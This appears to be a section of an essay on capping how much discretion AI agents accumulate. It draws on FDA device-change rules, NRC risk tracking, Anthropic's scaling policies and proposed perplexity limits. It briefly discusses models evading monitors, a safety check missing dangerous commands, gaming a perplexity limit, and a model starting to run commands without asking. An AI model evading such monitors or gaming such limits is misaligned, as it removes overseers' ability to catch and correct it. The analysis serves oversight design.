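### Where a limit could come from

The nearest equivalent is probably people's ability to correct or withdraw a system. As long as they can still find its mistakes and undo them in time, extra discretion does limited damage.

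Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days. Its reviewers take 10 days on average to find a bad change that an agent has made, and repairing it takes 5. If the agent makes more changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, the search might take proportionally longer. At 2.5 times the present volume, the search takes 25 days and the repair 5, which uses up all 30. The permitted total is then 2.5 times the present number of unreviewed changes, and nobody had to pick that figure. (Some mistakes take longer than average to find, so a careful company would stop well short of it.)

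Unlike a slot in a steel housing, this limit can shrink because the agent is reliable. The people who used to do its work move on, and after a year or two the company can no longer switch it off for a week. The company would have to check for this, perhaps by working without the agent for a day every few months, and lower the total if the day goes badly.

The total can also be based on a cap on possible harm, and nuclear regulation is the best-developed case. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that its neighbours already face, with a similar goal for cancer. The NRC's guideline of at most one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years serves those goals. The commissioners chose the 0.1%, though engineers can calculate a great deal from it. A harm cap for AI would need the same kind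 of choice.

The remaining option is for a company or a government to choose the level. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution for Claude, where it plans to extend autonomy as trust grows. The plan doesn't define a unit of autonomy or set a total. In the meantime, the company asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to adjust, retrain or shut down AI systems.

Anthropic comes closest to setting a ceiling when it discusses high-stakes power that nobody can take back. It regards giving AI systems such power as a much bigger step, and wants to avoid it for now wherever possible. This limit also depends on the ability to correct. It wouldn't obviously stop a long series of grants that the company could revoke one at a time but would find very hard to revoke together once thousands of customers had built their work around them.

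### Whether authorised increases count

People who agree on a total may still disagree about what counts against it. A developer who tests an agent, finds that it handles small purchases well and then lets it make larger ones is doing what the constitution describes. If that increase counts against the total, the developers with the best evidence for extending discretion reach the limit first. This is an argument for counting only undeclared change, which means that the developer's control has weakened. Usama and Qadir's leakage measure does this by ignoring everything inside the developer's declared scope.

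The opposing view is that the total grows through authorisations that are each reasonable, as in bio-creep, and that nobody asks whether the company would have approved the whole change at once.

Whether authorised increases count towards the total depends on how the total was set. If it was based on reviewers' ability to find and undo mistakes, authorised increases have to count, because the reviewers' workload is the same whoever permitted the decisions. If the purpose is to learn whether a model does what its developer intended, only undeclared change is relevant. It therefore makes sense to keep one account for undeclared change, with a limit close to zero, and another for all widening of discretion, with a higher limit.

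Reaching the higher limit could trigger a review rather than a ban on further widening. Someone other than the people who approved the steps would review the whole distance from the reference model. This answers much of the complaint about penalising success, since a developer with good evidence would lose little besides some time.

Exempting authorised change from the total also has a practical weakness. If tests show that a model has started running commands without asking, the developer can update the documentation to permit it, and the change no longer counts. Usama and Qadir guard against this by having developers publish a fingerprint before training. Without a similar safeguard, developers may come to treat any change they notice and accept as authorised.

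### Medical devices: the count restarts at each clearance

Two American regulators have had to settle this question for their own industries, and they settled it differently.

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The manufacturer may later make minor changes without a new 510(k), but needs one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

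Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, the manufacturer compares the changed device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k) and considers all the changes since that clearance together. Several changes that are each too small to require a submission may therefore require one as a group. The manufacturer does this assessment itself and keeps the records.

RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, noted in its coverage of the draft guidance that a software change most likely needs no new 510(k) if it only returns a device to its last cleared specifications. The total therefore measures how far the device is from those fixed specifications, not how many times it has changed.

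Once the FDA clears the new version, however, that version becomes the point of comparison and the count restarts at zero. Between clearances, the rule measures changes against a fixed reference, as a drawing does. But it sets no limit on the total change over a long series of clearances, because the reference moves each time, as it does in the workshop that makes each plate by copying the last one.

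A predetermined change control plan goes further in exempting declared changes. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve such a plan along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what effect the changes will have, separately and together. It can then make those changes without a new submission. Any change outside the plan is still subject to the ordinary rule.

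The same law contains a safeguard against bio-creep. Only the version that the FDA cleared before any of the planned changes may serve as the predicate for a later device. A manufacturer can update its software 20 times under a plan, but neither it nor a competitor can use the twentieth version as a predicate. A similar rule for AI would let a developer widen an agent's permissions under an agreed plan, but would require the next model to be measured against the permissions from before the plan.

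### Nuclear plants: authorised increases stay on the books

The NRC's total consists almost entirely of authorised changes. Its *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, issued in January 2018, is guidance for plant owners who use risk calculations to support a request to change the terms of their licence. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. A second measure, the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity, has limits ten times as strict.

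The NRC would not normally consider an increase of more than 10 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. It considers an increase of between 1 and 10 if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 100. For an increase below 1, the owner usually doesn't have to calculate the total, unless there are signs that it is well above 100.

Those limits apply to each request separately, so an owner could get around them by making many small requests. For example, the owner of a plant with a total of 50 per million might make 20 requests that each add 0.8. Each would count as very small, but together they would add 16, which is more than the NRC would normally consider in one request, and bring the plant's total to 66.

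The guide asks owners to track the combined effect of their changes and submit it with each new request. An increase in risk stays on the record even after it has been approved. Ideally, the plant's risk model already includes the earlier changes, so each new calculation starts from the plant's current state.

Plant owners can also combine several changes in one request and offset increases in risk with reductions. The NRC doesn't want them to offset one large increase with many small reductions, because that could create a new dominant source of risk. An AI developer that tracks its models' net discretion would need the same restriction. Otherwise, it could offset permission to delete customer records by withdrawing 30 trivial permissions.

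The NRC treats the numerical limits as gradual boundaries, and its staff weigh the cumulative record as one consideration among several. The core damage figures come from a model of the plant because a rate of one in 10,000 years is too low to check by observation. A running total is possible because changes in core damage frequency can be added together and someone other than the plant's owner reviews the record. This arrangement may change. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes a wholesale revision of the commission's regulations.

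### Anthropic's triggers for reassessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. It covers capability and safeguards rather than discretion, but it is a rare example of an AI company specifying how much change may accumulate before someone must do a new assessment.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model to have one. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the first four would have about 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 and 5.1 times that of the last assessed model. The fourth would trigger an assessment even though each step was well below a factor of four. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning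 and similar improvements also triggered one. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure these improvements.

The comparison point moved forward after every assessment, as it does for medical devices. That did less harm here because the comparison point determined only when to test, and the capability thresholds used in the tests did not change. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards in place before deploying it, or else restrict or withdraw it.

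The weakness is that the company keeps the account and can also rewrite the rules. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and in one domain it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy mentioned. The next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's reason, that rushed tests are worse, is fair, but a plant owner who missed a deadline couldn't extend it themselves.

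Version 3.0 replaced much of this in February 2026. According to Anthropic, the new version requires risk reports every three to six months, covering all its deployed models, with outside review in some circumstances. Under a later clarification, the company remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more forgiving. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company wouldn't follow, but observes that the reports still depend largely on self-reporting.

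By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version that year. Some amendments tightened it, such as one that let the company's oversight trust request outside reviews. But a policy that changes every month or two can still drift, so it would be worth comparing each version with the first as well as with the one before it.

One threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and version 3.0 fixed the reference as the pace between 2018 and 2024. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two conclusions Anthropic reached about this threshold in November 2026. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. In a securities filing dated a day later, it stated that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner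 points out that both can be true. The result depended on whether Anthropic assessed one model or the series.

| Rule | Reference point | Unit | Who keeps the account | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, ordinary changes | Last cleared version | None (judgement of safety and effectiveness) | Manufacturer | New submission, after which the count restarts |
| FDA, change plan | Version cleared with the plan | Whatever the plan specifies | Manufacturer | Changes outside the plan come under the ordinary rule |
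| NRC | Current plant, with earlier increases on record | Accidents per reactor-year | Plant owner, with NRC review | NRC can refuse the change |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Last fully assessed model; fixed capability thresholds | Effective compute and months | Anthropic | New assessment, then stronger safeguards or restrictions |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Fixed capability thresholds | Months between reports | Anthropic, with some outside review | Risk report; pausing is at the company's discretion |

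### Replenishing the budget after good performance

It seems fair to give an agent with a long clean record more discretion, and the arithmetic supports this if the budget is a cap on harm. After 3,000 independent decisions without a serious mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. If it will accept one expected serious mistake a year, it can allow 1,000 such decisions a year. After 30,000 clean decisions, it can allow 10,000 a year.

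The calculation holds only for the kind of decision in the agent's record. Thousands of correct refunds of $20 are weak evidence about refunds of $20,000. A short record can also be clean by luck. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 decisions on average has a 37% chance of making none in its first 1,000. If agents get more discretion for a clean record, everyone involved has a reason to classify a doubtful incident as minor.

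If the budget is based instead on people's ability to correct the system, good performance shouldn't replenish it. An agent's clean record doesn't help people find its next mistake sooner, and may delay them by making approval a habit. Room in the budget has to come from better monitoring, keeping backups longer, adding reviewers, or withdrawing permissions the agent already has. The NRC's offsets follow the same principle, since the owner has to remove some risk and can't rely on a good year's record.

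### Resetting it at each generation

Resetting the budget for each new model turns the cumulative limit back into a per-step limit. If each generation gets 5 units and a new model arrives every two and a half months, the budgets add up to 24 units a year. One reason to reset anyway is that a new model may share little with the last one apart from its name.

When a new model takes over, trust should reset, rather than the running total. The evidence that justified wide permissions came from the old model, so the new one should start with fewer and earn the rest. In practice, permissions tend to carry over because they stay in the settings file when the model changes. The new model then inherits all the discretion its predecessor earned, but a total reset to zero would not count it.

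A full restart for every release would be slow, and few customers would accept losing most of their agent's permissions five times a year. A compromise is to carry over permissions for actions that people can easily undo and require fresh evidence for the rest. The total since the original reference model should carry over in either case. If that model becomes obsolete, a bridge test like the one Lonkar proposes can connect it to a new one.

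### Limits on capability

In late 2026, leaders of two AI companies discussed industry-wide limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reasoning that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

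A limit set "relative to people" can move. If human ability includes what people can do with AI assistance, better AI raises the limit on AI. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal so far has only one of the entries in the table above, a possible unit.

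That unit is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one in four on average, using the geometric mean, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the model's loss. A week or so earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based partly on this measure. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

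Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one in 16. The model that splits the word into two tokens has a perplexity of 4 per token, and the model that splits it into four has a perplexity of 2. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to the limit. A shared test scored per word or per character would fix this.

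Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the first point.

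| Model | Loss | Score on a broad capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed, so a budget measured in loss would have recorded almost none of that rise. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

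*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a crude example of how the limit could be gamed. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns that letter a probability of zero, so the model's perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and could catch up very quickly once it rose. They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would gain time and people could amend it later.

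The same build-up could happen with discretion. If a cap holds permissions steady through four generations while the models improve, customers will have agents that can do much more than they are allowed to, and may widen all their permissions at once when the cap rises. Raising the cap in small stages, with time between them to find mistakes, would be safer.

All these proposals limit capability, which doesn't limit discretion. A company could keep its models' perplexity constant and still make unattended operation the default for every customer. It could also pass a capability threshold and keep every human approval in place. Monitoring connects capability and discretion. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Jared Kaplan wants direct tests of whether models can evade their monitors.

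Results from such tests could also set a limit on discretion. Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in its study. If 22% of a later model's dangerous commands got past the same check, a company would have to halve the number reaching the check to keep the number missed from rising, for instance by returning some riskier tasks to people.
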